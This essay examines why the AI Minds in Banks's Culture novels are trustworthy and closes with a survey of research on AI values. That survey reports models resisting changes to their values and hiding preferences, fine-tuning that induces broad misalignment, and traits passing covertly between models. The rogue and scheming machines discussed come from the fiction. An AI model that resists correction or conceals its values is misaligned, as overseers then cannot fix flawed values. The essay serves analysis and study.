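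Boredom is a weaker basis for trust than morality would be, because a machine that wants entertainment may not find people entertaining. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, collects passages from *Excession* about how slow humans seem to the machines. For a drone, a month is like a series of life sentences. When the Minds have no ships to run or civilisations to deal with, they retreat into what they call Infinite Fun, where they imagine universes with different physical laws and play in them. If they cared most about avoiding boredom, they would have good reason to stay there and leave the Orbitals to the glorified calculators.

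A dislike of repetition is another taste that a machine may or may not have. The Culture's designers make their AIs enjoy their own thinking, and other designers could make a machine that enjoys copying itself. So the claim about boredom depends on the claim about design. Banks more or less accepts this when he says that a self-copying machine does turn up in the galaxy every now and again, probably by accident. He is still confident because he thinks it wouldn't last long against beings of "a more rounded wit", who only want to alter its software a bit and make friends. So better machines would stop it, whatever it thought of copying itself.

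### What AIs inherit from their makers

A passage in the sixth chapter of *Look to Windward*, which Fetlińska quotes, helps the defenders most because Banks describes the danger there in nearly the same terms as his critics. He writes that anyone building a mind that could easily become much greater than their own has no interest in creating one "which loathed you" and might start "dreaming up ways to exterminate you". The Culture's AIs, he writes, "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species", and something of the makers' character always remains in them. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* summarises the passage in the same way and adds that this holds however different and more advanced the machines' thinking becomes.

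So the charge that Banks never noticed the problem is wrong. He also offers a solution that could apply to the first AIs, since they had makers too. In the essay, he expects life in space to teach people to share. If it made those makers cooperative, they could have passed that trait on to their machines.

Some of the passing on happens through teaching, which helps fill the gap in the designers' list. Banks says that the average Culture person, "human or machine", knows how lucky they are, and that part of their education, at the start and throughout life, is learning that others no less worthy have suffered and are still suffering. Culture AIs may therefore learn concern for others after their designers have made them curious enough to pay attention.

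Banks expects those cooperative habits to form over the long term, especially over generations, but the Culture had AI from about the time it moved into space. An AI built a few decades too early, before the habits had formed, might have inherited a commercial outlook instead. Banks also says that the Culture's formation was much less easy and more troubled than its later manner would suggest, but that the story is too complicated to tell. If machines take after the society that makes them, that story should contain the explanation.

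The passage also explains why makers would want a machine that doesn't loathe them, but not how they would get one. Parents want to raise children who won't rob them, yet some children rob their parents anyway. A machine could also learn its makers' values thoroughly without adopting them, and it would then be very good at sounding as if it shared them. Researchers have begun to study how real AI systems take on values, but nobody in *Look to Windward* seems to doubt that the method works.

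#### Marain

Marain, the Culture's language, is part of this upbringing, since Banks told Roberts that it encourages people to think "even humanely". *The Player of Games* uses language to explain why Gurgeh's values begin to shift in the Empire of Azad, a brutal interstellar state where he speaks the local language, Eächic, nearly all the time. His drone companion, Flere-Imsaho, has heard from the Minds that Culture people who go without Marain for long tend to change, because they begin to think in the other language. Eächic is an ordinary language that simply evolved, and the drone believes it replaces compassion with sentimentality and cooperation with aggression. The drone expects a fairly innocent man like Gurgeh to pick up some of these tendencies.

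Marain could help good values last from one generation to the next, since everyone who learned to speak would also get some practice in thinking kindly. But it can't explain where the values came from, because according to the same passage, minds much smarter than the drone designed the language. They must have already wanted people to be humane when they designed a language to encourage it.

Marain's effect on its speakers is uncertain even within the story. Flere-Imsaho suspects that the language is overrated, and defers to the Minds only because they still admire it after ten thousand years, but they are judging their own work. The evidence also concerns a human who spent some months abroad, and language may not influence a Mind that can invent new physical laws for amusement as easily. Banks mentions in the essay that people well outside the Culture use Marain, while some of its own citizens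 don't speak it. If the language had a large effect, those outsiders should be noticeably kinder than their neighbours, and he doesn't claim that they are.

#### Shared feelings

Fetlińska asks why such powerful machines respect the freedom of such inferior creatures, and answers that the Minds have human-like emotions, which lead them to feel sentiment, empathy and respect for biological life. In Banks's short story "Descendant", an intelligent spacesuit carries its owner's body for thirty-four days after he dies. When asked why it didn't leave him behind and travel faster, the suit replies, "Call it sentiment." In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service* blames itself for the end of a love affair between two humans, and is still trying to reconcile them forty years later, in the middle of a galactic crisis.

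These are good reasons to think that Banks imagined the Minds as caring, rather than as calculating machines that find kindness efficient. But a machine that has feelings about people could also dislike them. Fetlińska also quotes a drone that never could stand "the squidgy great slow lumps", and another that wouldn't look for truth inside the minds of "mere animals". Humans feel both empathy and contempt, so a machine that takes after them could acquire either.

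A Mind could acquire its makers' faults as well. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* argues that the Culture's citizens want it to meddle in other societies because this gives their comfortable lives some meaning, and that the Minds do the meddling for them and have to live with the results. The Mind that runs Masaq' Orbital, where most of the novel takes place, is a veteran of the Idiran War. It mourns a twin Mind that it lost there, and in the end chooses to die, after making sure that its disappearance won't kill anyone on the Orbital. This strongly suggests that Banks did think about a machine's conscience. But the Minds took both their conscience and their habit of intervening from the people who made them, and that habit had recently led to the deaths of five billion Chelgrians.

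### Which machines stay

In the same chapter of *Look to Windward*, Banks describes the untainted AIs that Sublime almost at once. Fetlińska explains that the makers of these AIs try to leave out their own consciousness, morality and values, and that the results are known as "perfect AIs". The reviewer says they always Sublime. The Culture, more or less alone among civilisations, seems to take this as "almost a personal insult".

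Readers have remembered the passage differently. In the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader cites it to explain why the Minds are so quirky, saying that a well-balanced Mind Sublimes as soon as it is switched on. Another remembers that this applied only to perfect abstract reasoners, free of any cultural mores. The second version agrees with Fetlińska and the review. If the first were right, the Culture would be run by unbalanced Minds. On the correct version, the Minds that stay just have something in this universe they care about.

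This selection helps with the persistence question by removing indifferent machines. It also helps a little with the checking question, because a machine that is still present a week after its makers switched it on has shown that it isn't wholly indifferent.

But the machine may have stayed for a bad reason. Suppose the cruel Affront built a Mind that shared their values. It would have strong attachments to this universe, including to hurting people in it, and no reason to leave. Subliming therefore removes AIs with no inherited values but not those with terrible ones. We can conclude that the remaining Minds are kind only if we already know that their makers were kind.

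Dissenters can also leave the Culture without leaving the universe, and this too affects who remains. Before the Idiran War, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral and became the Peace faction. Banks says many of them never came back, because the Culture wouldn't renounce the future use of force. Those who stayed away still have millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Losing so many dissenters must have made the Culture's values more uniform and stable, but the dissenters it lost were pacifists. If the same thing happened after every serious disagreement, the Culture could end up with very stable values that its founders would have disliked.

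The perfect AIs are also a problem for moral convergence. They are the closest the series comes to testing what an intelligence wants when nobody has told it what to want. If the values Banks lists were natural to every sentient being, a mind with no cultural bias should hold them in their purest form and be the most eager to relieve suffering. Instead, it leaves at once, which Banks told Roberts is ultimately a selfish act. A defender of convergence could say that the perfect AI sees a higher good that we can't, but that good evidently doesn't include looking after anyone it leaves behind.

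So a defender has to choose between inheritance and convergence. Inheritance has better support, since Banks put it into a novel as part of the history of AI, while "sentient values" is a phrase from an interview. But if the Minds inherited their kindness, it depends on who happened to build them, whereas convergence would have made it close to inevitable.

### How the Minds keep each other in line

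Even well-made Minds will sometimes go wrong, and Banks describes what happens then. The Culture's humans rely on manners, and may stop inviting an offender to parties or write sarcastic anonymous articles about them. Minds do much the same to each other, and gave the *Grey Area* a rude nickname. A LessWrong reader suggests that the other Minds stop at name-calling because protecting a few humans from mistreatment isn't worth the risk of a Mind getting hurt. If so, disapproval protects citizens only as long as the offending Mind cares what its peers think.

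The essay describes a procedure for more serious cases. Banks admits that the way the Culture creates AIs leaves a small number with personality problems like those of its human megalomaniacs and misfits. The Culture lets these AIs choose among a cooperative redesign, a more limited role than they might have had, and a constrained exile. This is gentler than what BorisTheBrave remembers from *Excession*, where the Culture destroys a Mind that goes rogue. An Eccentric can apparently go on much as it likes.

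*The Player of Games* shows one of the failures in detail. Mawhrin-Skel is a small, spiteful drone that the Culture built for Special Circumstances, its espionage and dirty-work branch. The Culture lets a drone's personality develop during construction, and accepts some unpredictability so that drones can be individuals. Mawhrin-Skel turned out to be unsuitable and refused to let anyone change its personality, so it lost its best weapons and had to live among civilians, which it resents. It tempts Gurgeh into cheating at a game, then blackmails him into asking for its reinstatement.

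This example of policing is less reassuring than it first looks. The makers noticed the fault, gave the drone a choice and disarmed it, so that it could still ruin a man's reputation but not kill him. But at the end of the book the narrator signs off with two names, revealing that Mawhrin-Skel was also Flere-Imsaho, the fussy companion who watched over Gurgeh's values in Azad. Gurgeh spent years in the company of both drones without realising that they were the same machine. Mawhrin-Skel's blackmail had pushed him into the mission for which Special Circumstances wanted him. The drone may have been acting the embittered reject all along, in which case the best-known design failure in the series wasn't a failure.

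Peers can correct only what they can detect. In Banks's own example of a self-correcting society, Culture citizens can change sex, so if their society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose to belong to it, and the imbalance would show up in the population. A Mind whose values drift gives no comparable sign unless it acts on them. Fetlińska notes that the Minds in *Excession* sometimes hide the discovery of whole civilisations from one another. The Minds that tricked the Affront into the crisis thought they were doing right, and in her account they also manage the Culture's response to it.

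Norman puts more trust in the society as a whole. He argues that the structure that gives the Culture's people their freedom could also serve an empire, and that the Culture prevents this by constantly analysing itself and changing. In *Look to Windward*, Huyler disagrees. He is a dead Chelgrian general whose personality travels inside the head of the soldier sent to attack Masaq', and he asks whether anyone in the Culture has even suggested disbanding Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, after what it did to his people. He isn't impartial, but the question is fair, because a society may examine its mistakes carefully without examining the habit that led to them.

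Policing can still do a great deal. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each Mind in a line designs the next, with a 0.001 chance each time that the good values are lost. (Here a Mind either keeps its values or loses them outright, unlike in the earlier example, where each generation kept a little less of its concern for people.) The chance that the values survive 1,000 generations is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If other Minds notice and correct 99 per cent of the failures, the chance of an uncorrected loss falls to 0.00001 per generation, and the chance that the values survive all 1,000 rises to about 99 per cent. If they correct only 90 per cent, the values still have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

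That is a large improvement from a fairly ordinary precaution, and it makes the Culture's long record much less mysterious. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If a flaw in the standard design affected every new Mind, the Minds doing the checking would share it and would not recognize it as a flaw.

It also assumes that most Minds started out good. Suppose instead that the founders got it wrong, so that most Minds are cruel, and that each cruel Mind has the same 0.001 chance of producing a kind successor. Without correction, about 63 per cent of the lines would produce at least one kind Mind within 1,000 generations. But the cruel majority would regard each kind Mind as a fault, and if it corrected 99 per cent of them, only about 1 per cent of the lines would produce one that escaped correction in that time.

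## The reply that a novel owes no explanation

Some defenders of Banks think it is a mistake to search the novels for an explanation. They agree that he never explains how the first Minds became trustworthy, but deny that this is a fault. Every novelist has to assume something, they argue, and Banks assumed kind machines because he wanted to write about the people who live with them. Some add that he was too suspicious of the Culture to offer it as a plan. Philosophers also sometimes assume a hard problem is solved so they can study what would follow.

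### Life after scarcity

Banks opens his essay with what he considers its most important point: "The Culture doesn't really exist." He wasn't describing humanity's future either. UnHerd (2019) notes that the series runs from Earth's Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and that the humans who fill its galaxy don't come from Earth. The article concludes that Banks couldn't predict a future he didn't show, though in another sense the novels do predict it.

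The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), argues that Banks's real subject was how culture changes. He complains that most science fiction combines new technology with very old societies. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, feudal houses fight with energy weapons, though a feudal society couldn't make such weapons and wouldn't survive their invention. Banks instead lets the technology change the society. Once a drone can follow a violent person everywhere, nobody needs criminal courts, and the state loses one of its main reasons to exist.

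Heath thinks the values of most societies have served practical needs. People under constant military threat celebrate courage, and people who depend on shared labour despise laziness. In the Culture, machines meet those needs, so the values that spread are the ones people find most attractive. Heath calls such a culture "purely memetic", after Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for an idea or habit that people copy from one another. He asks what anyone would live for in it. Work gives most people a sense of purpose, and a hobby can't replace it, because it wouldn't matter if the hobbyist stopped. The Culture's answer is Contact, since bringing freedom to others gives its own people something serious to do.

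Heath says very little here about the Minds' goodness. He writes that a "benevolent technocracy of AIs" makes all the important decisions, and in the next sentence he asks what is left for humanity. He may say more about the Minds elsewhere, since he explains in In Due Course's *On Iain M. Banks* that the essay is the first half of a longer piece. But the first half shows that a reader can get a lot from the novels without asking why the machines are kind.

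In the comments under Heath's essay, one reader objected that the Culture runs on unlimited energy from another dimension, which is magic by another name. Another replied that magic is fine, because the novels are an elaborate thought experiment about what would follow if scarcity ended, and it doesn't matter how likely that is. By the same reasoning, the novels wouldn't have to explain how their AIs became benevolent.

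Norman defends the missing history on literary grounds. He borrows the critic Fredric Jameson's idea that a utopia can be useful because it breaks with the present. Banks presents the Culture "already fully developed with scant attention paid to its history", which Norman considers a powerful way to get readers to imagine life without inequality, exploitation, violence and greed. If Banks had started from the present and added one reform at a time, readers might never have got past their objections to the first reform.

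Norman also thinks Banks was writing about his own time. Banks drafted *The Player of Games* in 1979 and revised it before it was published in 1988, a period that almost matches Margaret Thatcher's time in office. Norman sees her Britain in the Empire of Azad, where an unfair property tax drives people off the land and into shantytowns that supply the city with cheap labour. A satirist can get readers to notice such things at home without explaining how the machines came to be designed. Banks told Roberts he had never worked out the Culture's past, and he evidently didn't feel he needed that explanation.

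This is a good defence of leaving things out, but it understates the importance of the benevolent AIs. Norman points out that only the Minds can turn the energy from that other dimension into usable matter, so the Culture's abundance depends on them. Heath's example also depends on benevolent AIs, because a drone can replace the courts only if people can trust it. If ordinary factories had ended scarcity, people would presumably still fight over who controlled them. Banks is therefore exploring how people live when a reliable guardian provides everything, which is a narrower subject than life without scarcity. He is entitled to assume both the abundance and the guardian, but readers would be wrong to attribute the guardian's effects to abundance.

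### Banks's doubts about his own utopia

In his New Atlantis essay on the Culture, Alan Jacobs calls the Minds "omnipotent and omnibenevolent" and says that none of them ever harms a person. He then spends much of the essay giving reasons to doubt this. In *Use of Weapons*, Diziet Sma, an agent of the espionage branch Special Circumstances, admits that her side thinks it is right, and even that it can prove it, but can never be sure. At the end of *Look to Windward*, the Culture sends a partly sentient "terror weapon" to kill a Chelgrian assassin. It tortures him to death and stays for a while to look at the body. Nobody else is there to be frightened, so deterrence can't be the reason. Jacobs wonders whether Banks was hinting at something cruel in the Culture's care for others, or was just enjoying himself too much.

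Jacobs compares Special Circumstances to the child in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a closet. He finds a "dissonance" between what Banks says about the Culture in his own voice and what happens in the stories. Heath takes the Minds' benevolence for granted, but he still thinks the Culture resembles the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb every society they meet. The difference, in his view, is that Banks tricks the reader into sympathising with the Culture. Contact believes it is helping the good side win, but an outsider would see it turning every society into a copy of the Culture.

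Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made a similar defence in September 2025 when debating BorisTheBrave's essay. One placed the series in a genre called "critical utopia" and said that more than half the books are about how hard it is to keep the Culture's ideals while living among other societies. Another compared the novels to James Bond films, saying that readers learn about as much about the Culture from Special Circumstances as Bond's audience learns about England, where real spies sit in meetings. On this view, the novels are about exceptional events, so readers shouldn't expect to learn how the Culture handles routine matters. Someone else pointed out that Banks may have left some threats from inside the Culture out of the books, since a lack of evidence in the text proves nothing either way. For the same reason, a defender can't assume that the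 Culture has an excellent safety programme that Banks didn't mention.

Banks was less ambivalent than these readers. When Roberts asked how far his writing endorses the Culture's point of view, he answered, "Probably too much." He said he had started *Consider Phlebas* by trying hard to make the Culture look like the bad guys, but he identified with it: "La Culture: c'est moi". In 2008 he told CNN that he would love to live there and called it his "secular heaven". This remark so annoyed one Hacker News commenter, who had read the books as a warning, that they gave up on the series as a left-wing *Atlas Shrugged*. Others replied that an author has no special authority over what his books mean. Banks could also want to live in the Culture without believing that anyone could get there.

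The bigger difficulty is that Banks mostly questions whether the Culture should interfere with outsiders and whether its citizens have anything worthwhile to do. He hardly ever asks whether a Hub might turn on the billions of people in its care. Jacobs does raise the possibility of Minds becoming malicious or sadistic, but drops it at once, writing "It doesn't bear thinking of." So the novels make the Culture's foreign policy look bad, but a reader can accept every criticism Banks makes and still believe that a superintelligence would look after its own people.

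#### Whether the Minds are too good for the stories

Jacobs also makes a literary complaint, that nobody can write stories about people who are perfectly nice and get everything they want instantly. He says this is why Banks keeps going back to Contact, where the conflict is. He adds that if no stories can be told about such people, they aren't people in any sense we would recognise. He means the citizens, but the complaint fits the Minds even better, since they are the kindest and most capable characters in the series. A Hacker News commenter compared utopias to Superman, who seems boring and too perfect to beat if one doesn't understand him well. For writers who do, the commenter said, the difficulty is conveying his perfection and goodness, and utopias can be interesting in the same way.

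Banks makes the Minds interesting by letting them quarrel, scheme, joke and misjudge things, but he rarely puts their good will towards their own citizens in doubt. This leaves their motives thinner than those of his human characters, and Norman's thesis unintentionally shows why that matters. He worries that the Minds resemble a stock figure from colonial adventure stories, the "Willing Slave" who is grateful to serve. He answers that any Mind is free to do no work for the Culture, and that looking after humans takes up only a tiny part of its attention. That clears the Culture of exploiting its machines, but it raises the question of why nearly all Minds look after people when nobody makes them.

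A novelist doesn't have to explain how AIs were engineered, but readers usually expect to learn why the main characters behave as they do. Banks partly meets this expectation in *Look to Windward*, where he says that AIs reflect the civilisation that made them and shows a Mind grieving over what it did in a war. That may well be enough explanation for a novel.

### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom, who set out the orthogonality thesis, later assumed, as Banks did, that AI turns out well, and he said so openly. His book *Superintelligence* was about what might happen if AI development goes wrong. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. In this "solved world", nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". He compares our position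 to that of a greyhound chasing a mechanical lure, and asks what the dog would do if it caught the lure.

The Independent picks out a disturbing example from the book, in which a superintelligent AI might be able to build a perfect substitute parent. Parents who insisted on raising their own children would then be harming them slightly for their own enjoyment. People without jobs might have hoped to find a purpose in their families, and Bostrom's assumption threatens even that.

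Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains how Bostrom's utopia goes further than most, which he calls "shallow". In a shallow utopia, people still fall ill, but everyone gets good free health care. There are still shortages, but the government shares goods fairly. While any disease remains, somebody can say that the purpose of life is to cure it. Bostrom has to remove all such problems to find out whether anything else would give life meaning. Hammerton (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, a review of the book, describes this as a move from the existential threat of AI to an "existentialist" one.

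Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who approves of the assumption, saying that Bostrom "smartly chose to imagine" an AI that does exactly what people ask. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, however, calls it "a fantasy" that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe while keeping the biology and desires of the African savanna. This objection is fair. A thought experiment may assume that superintelligence goes well, but if that would also change humans beyond recognition, it makes no sense to ask how people like us would spend the time.

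Banks answers that objection in his essay. He says the Culture's people have been through eras of living in virtual worlds and of splitting into physically different subspecies, and have returned, probably only temporarily, to something more "classical". He invented a history to explain why his humans are still so human, which makes it more noticeable that he didn't invent one to explain why the Minds are kind.

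*Deep Utopia* shows that assuming safe superintelligence can be a respectable method, but Bostrom's case differs from Banks's in two ways. Bostrom tells his readers plainly what he is assuming, while Banks says he takes AI for granted in the essay, where someone who reads only the novels won't see it. Bostrom had also already written a long book about how his assumption could be false, and Banks wrote no companion volume about failure.

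Bostrom stated his assumption plainly, but some readers still treated it as an aim. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), another review, says that he is describing "his hopes for the distant future". Agatonović (2025) goes further and calls deep utopia "a realistic goal" from the standpoint of technological maturity. Since these readers took Bostrom's assumption as an aim even though he begins with the word "suppose", a similar warning in the Culture novels would probably have made little difference.

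### The comparison with faster-than-light travel

Defenders could compare the Minds to the Culture's stardrives. They could argue that no sensible reader faults Banks for not explaining how to travel faster than light, so he shouldn't have to explain how the Minds became kind either.

Banks's essay treats stardrives and AI differently. He calls the physics behind his stardrives "totally fake" and admits he has no idea what the Energy Grid is, although his ships run on it. He ends by calling it all "impressive nonsense". He never writes about AI in this tone. He answers the arguments against it, says it is likely and probably inevitable for our species if we survive, and suggests we may create machine sentience within a century of the invention of electronics. So the existence of AI in the novels is partly a forecast.

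Banks predicted thinking machines with some confidence, but doubted the runaway process that would produce anything like a Mind. Norman reports that when an interviewer asked about the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines begin improving themselves faster than humans can follow, Banks replied, "I'll believe it when I see it." He hoped that real AIs would be friendly, but thought it only "quite possible" that they would help the civilisation they came from. The comparison with stardrives best suits the godlike guardians, because he made them up for the story.

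*Look to Windward* also describes how the Minds came to exist, in a passage Norman quotes. AIs began to design their own successors, sometimes without their creators' knowledge, which anyone worried about AI would probably find the most frightening detail in the series. Making such intelligences proved "not particularly challenging once you could build AIs in the first place". Banks is talking about making machines clever, not kind, but he still does more than leave the process unexplained, because he says this part was easy.

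The comparison also fails in a more basic way, because a faster-than-light engine has no intentions. Without faster-than-light travel, Banks could have put the Culture in orbit around a single star, with billions of people on each Orbital, and lost little of what he says about life without scarcity. He could not have removed the Minds' kindness without inventing a different society.

Some of Banks's admirers praise his realism, which makes it harder for them to call all of this a mere premise. Heath describes the drones that follow criminals as an "absolutely plausible extrapolation" from electronic ankle bracelets. Fetlińska reports that the critic Farah Mendlesohn sees the techniques of extrapolative fiction in *Excession*. Readers who admire Banks for working out what trustworthy machines would do to society can hardly object when somebody asks how likely such machines are.

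### What the defence doesn't cover

Critics can accept that a novelist owes no explanation and still object to how some readers use the novels. A film about a couple who win the lottery doesn't have to explain how to win, but a viewer who quits work because the couple looked happy has made a mistake, and the director isn't to blame. The same applies to the AI company leaders who name the Culture as a future they want, because people who build real machines have to make them kind, while Banks could assume his were.

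Bostrom asks what people will live for if superintelligence goes well. His answer could be correct even if superintelligence were almost certain to go badly. Anyone who wants to bring about his solved world also needs to know how likely success is, what would improve the odds, and what happens to everybody if the attempt fails. *Deep Utopia* isn't meant to cover this, and neither are the Culture novels. A reader who commented on Heath's essay seems to have understood this. They thought we would be very lucky to end up with anything as decent as the Culture, and wished there were reliable methods for getting an outcome at least that good.

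I think Banks, as a novelist, can't be faulted for assuming that the Culture's AIs are benevolent. But he also told Roberts that the Culture stories are "me at my most didactic", and that he thinks of stories as teaching in a sweet coating, so it is fair to ask whether the lesson depends on that assumption.

Banks distinguished a practical utopia from an idealistic one. A practical utopia is any society that does its best for everyone with whatever it has, and he thought even hunter-gatherers could manage it. Only the idealistic kind requires an end to scarcity. He called the practical kind a political argument, and it doesn't require superintelligence. But he doubted that human beings as they are could achieve even a practical utopia.

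But in the essay Banks also says he believes a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market, and that the planned economies of the twentieth century failed to give ordinary citizens a continual and decisive part in making and carrying out the plans. The Culture can't be evidence that such involvement would work, because its citizens vote and then a Hub usually does the rest. If Banks wanted the Culture to make socialism look workable, he gave it an advantage that no real government has had, and critics can reasonably hold that against his argument without faulting the novels.

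## What experiments on AI systems say about these explanations

Researchers have begun to collect evidence on claims similar to three of Banks's reasons for expecting kind machines. He thought that good values belong to intelligent, feeling beings in general, that existing AIs can give suitable desires to the AIs they design, and that a machine takes after the civilisation that made it. The researchers don't discuss Banks and might not accept the comparison. Their machines are also far less capable than Minds, and results about today's chatbots may not carry over to a superintelligence, which could understand its own training and its testers better than the testers do.

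Nearly all the experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, they train it on a much smaller set of example conversations and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers they like. Fine-tuning is any short extra round of training on chosen examples.

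### Ability and values

If intelligence brought good values, more capable models should have better values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 23 language models of very different ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options and counted how often the model chose each one.

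They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x), and also a variance σ²(x) because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The chance that the model prefers x to y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If, in an invented example, the parrot's average score is one point higher than the property rights' and each has a variance of 0.5, the distance is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences form a ranking rather than a set of unrelated answers.

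Models that scored higher on an exam of college-level knowledge had more consistent preferences. They rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled cases. Their preferences were also more similar to one another. Most of them preferred to avoid outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, and this preference was stronger in models with higher scores, although a few high-scoring models didn't share it.

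A defender of Banks could be pleased with this, since the more capable models have similar preferences and don't favour ruling by force. But the same method also turned up some ugly preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues worked out these rates from many separate choices, and they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. More capable models were also less willing to have their values changed. A kind Mind would presumably refuse to have its compassion removed, so this resistance isn't a fault in itself, but it would be a serious problem for makers who had got the values wrong and wanted to try again.

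Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' growing agreement comes from pretraining, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Agreement that comes from a shared source isn't evidence that the source is right. For moral convergence, the models would have to reach the same values independently, and none of these models did. The researchers also reduced a model's political bias by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, so its ability evidently hadn't determined its preferences.

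Forced choices call for caution because a model with no preference must still pick a letter, and its pick can depend on how the question is presented. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used two-option questions for a different purpose, found that some wordings pushed models strongly towards one position, whichever option appeared there. Like Mazeika's group, Tice, Radmard and colleagues averaged over both orders. That cancels a steady lean towards "A", but the result is still only a statement of preference, and the model gives up nothing by making it. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer in their own words, even the largest named the option they had scored highest only a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the scores predict something about behaviour but leave out a lot.

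Another way to study the question is to change a model's values and see how much training that takes. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this more or less incidentally, in an experiment that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on examples in which the assistant wrote computer code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. The teaching examples contained security holes too, so the effect presumably depends on what the examples imply about the sort of assistant that would write them.

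Researchers describe the effect in different ways. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* calls it, in its subtitle, an erosion of the model's safety training, which would make good conduct a layer that can wear off. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), other work has shown models taking on a consistent bad character. Neither description supports the idea that intelligence leads to goodness. If a model behaved well because it was clever enough to see what is right, training it on some careless programming exercises shouldn't have changed its conduct on unrelated subjects.

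Betley and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in GPT-4o and one open model made for coding, but their experiment doesn't show that more capable models are worse. The result also gives some reason for hope, because if bad traits tend to occur together, good ones might too. A developer could then teach a few good traits and get others without teaching them.

### Machines that train machines

In the Culture, existing AIs design new ones. Present developers don't yet go that far, but they already leave much of the teaching to AIs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when developers reward misbehaviour in models with a trained character, describes a typical method. The character comes from a constitution, a written set of rules for an AI. One Claude model writes documents that describe the rules in various settings. A later Claude model writes questions to which the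 rules apply, and an OpenAI model is given the constitution and answers them. The researchers keep the answers that follow the rules and train on them. A third Claude model then marks new answers against the constitution, and its marks determine the reward.

A worry about this arrangement is that the teacher may pass on traits it wasn't meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they tested it. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then gave it an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers, and its output never mentioned cats. When they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, it sometimes expressed a love of cats too, even answering "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

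If a fondness for cats can pass through a list of numbers, a worse trait might too, and nobody reading the numbers would find it. This is an odd but fairly close parallel to Banks's idea that something of the makers' character always remains in their machines. It gives no reassurance about which parts will remain. The effect may be narrower than it sounds. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Researchers had seen the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the same explanation applies there.

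In the larger test of machine teachers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) examined whether AI agents could deliberately correct another model's faults using methods they worked out themselves. The ten faults included deception, power seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in a small open model. Each agent surveyed the research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and then tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

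The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests for each fault, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part of a fault.

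The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than the originals on almost every fault in longer conversations, where an automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults, and the best machine method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the machine's score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck.

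Their smaller study is more relevant to Banks. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had only around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 therefore came close to Anthropic's result, but the two models differed very little in ability (156 against 158 on a common index), and people making the first Mind would face a much bigger gap.

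People chose the ten faults and the tests, and these agents looked for ways to score well. The rules of the main experiment forbade them to copy their own behaviour, or a stronger model's, into the model they were training. The agents therefore weren't passing on their own values, whereas a Culture Mind decides for itself what its successors should want. The experiment supports the claim that machines can be skilful teachers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would choose good values to teach.

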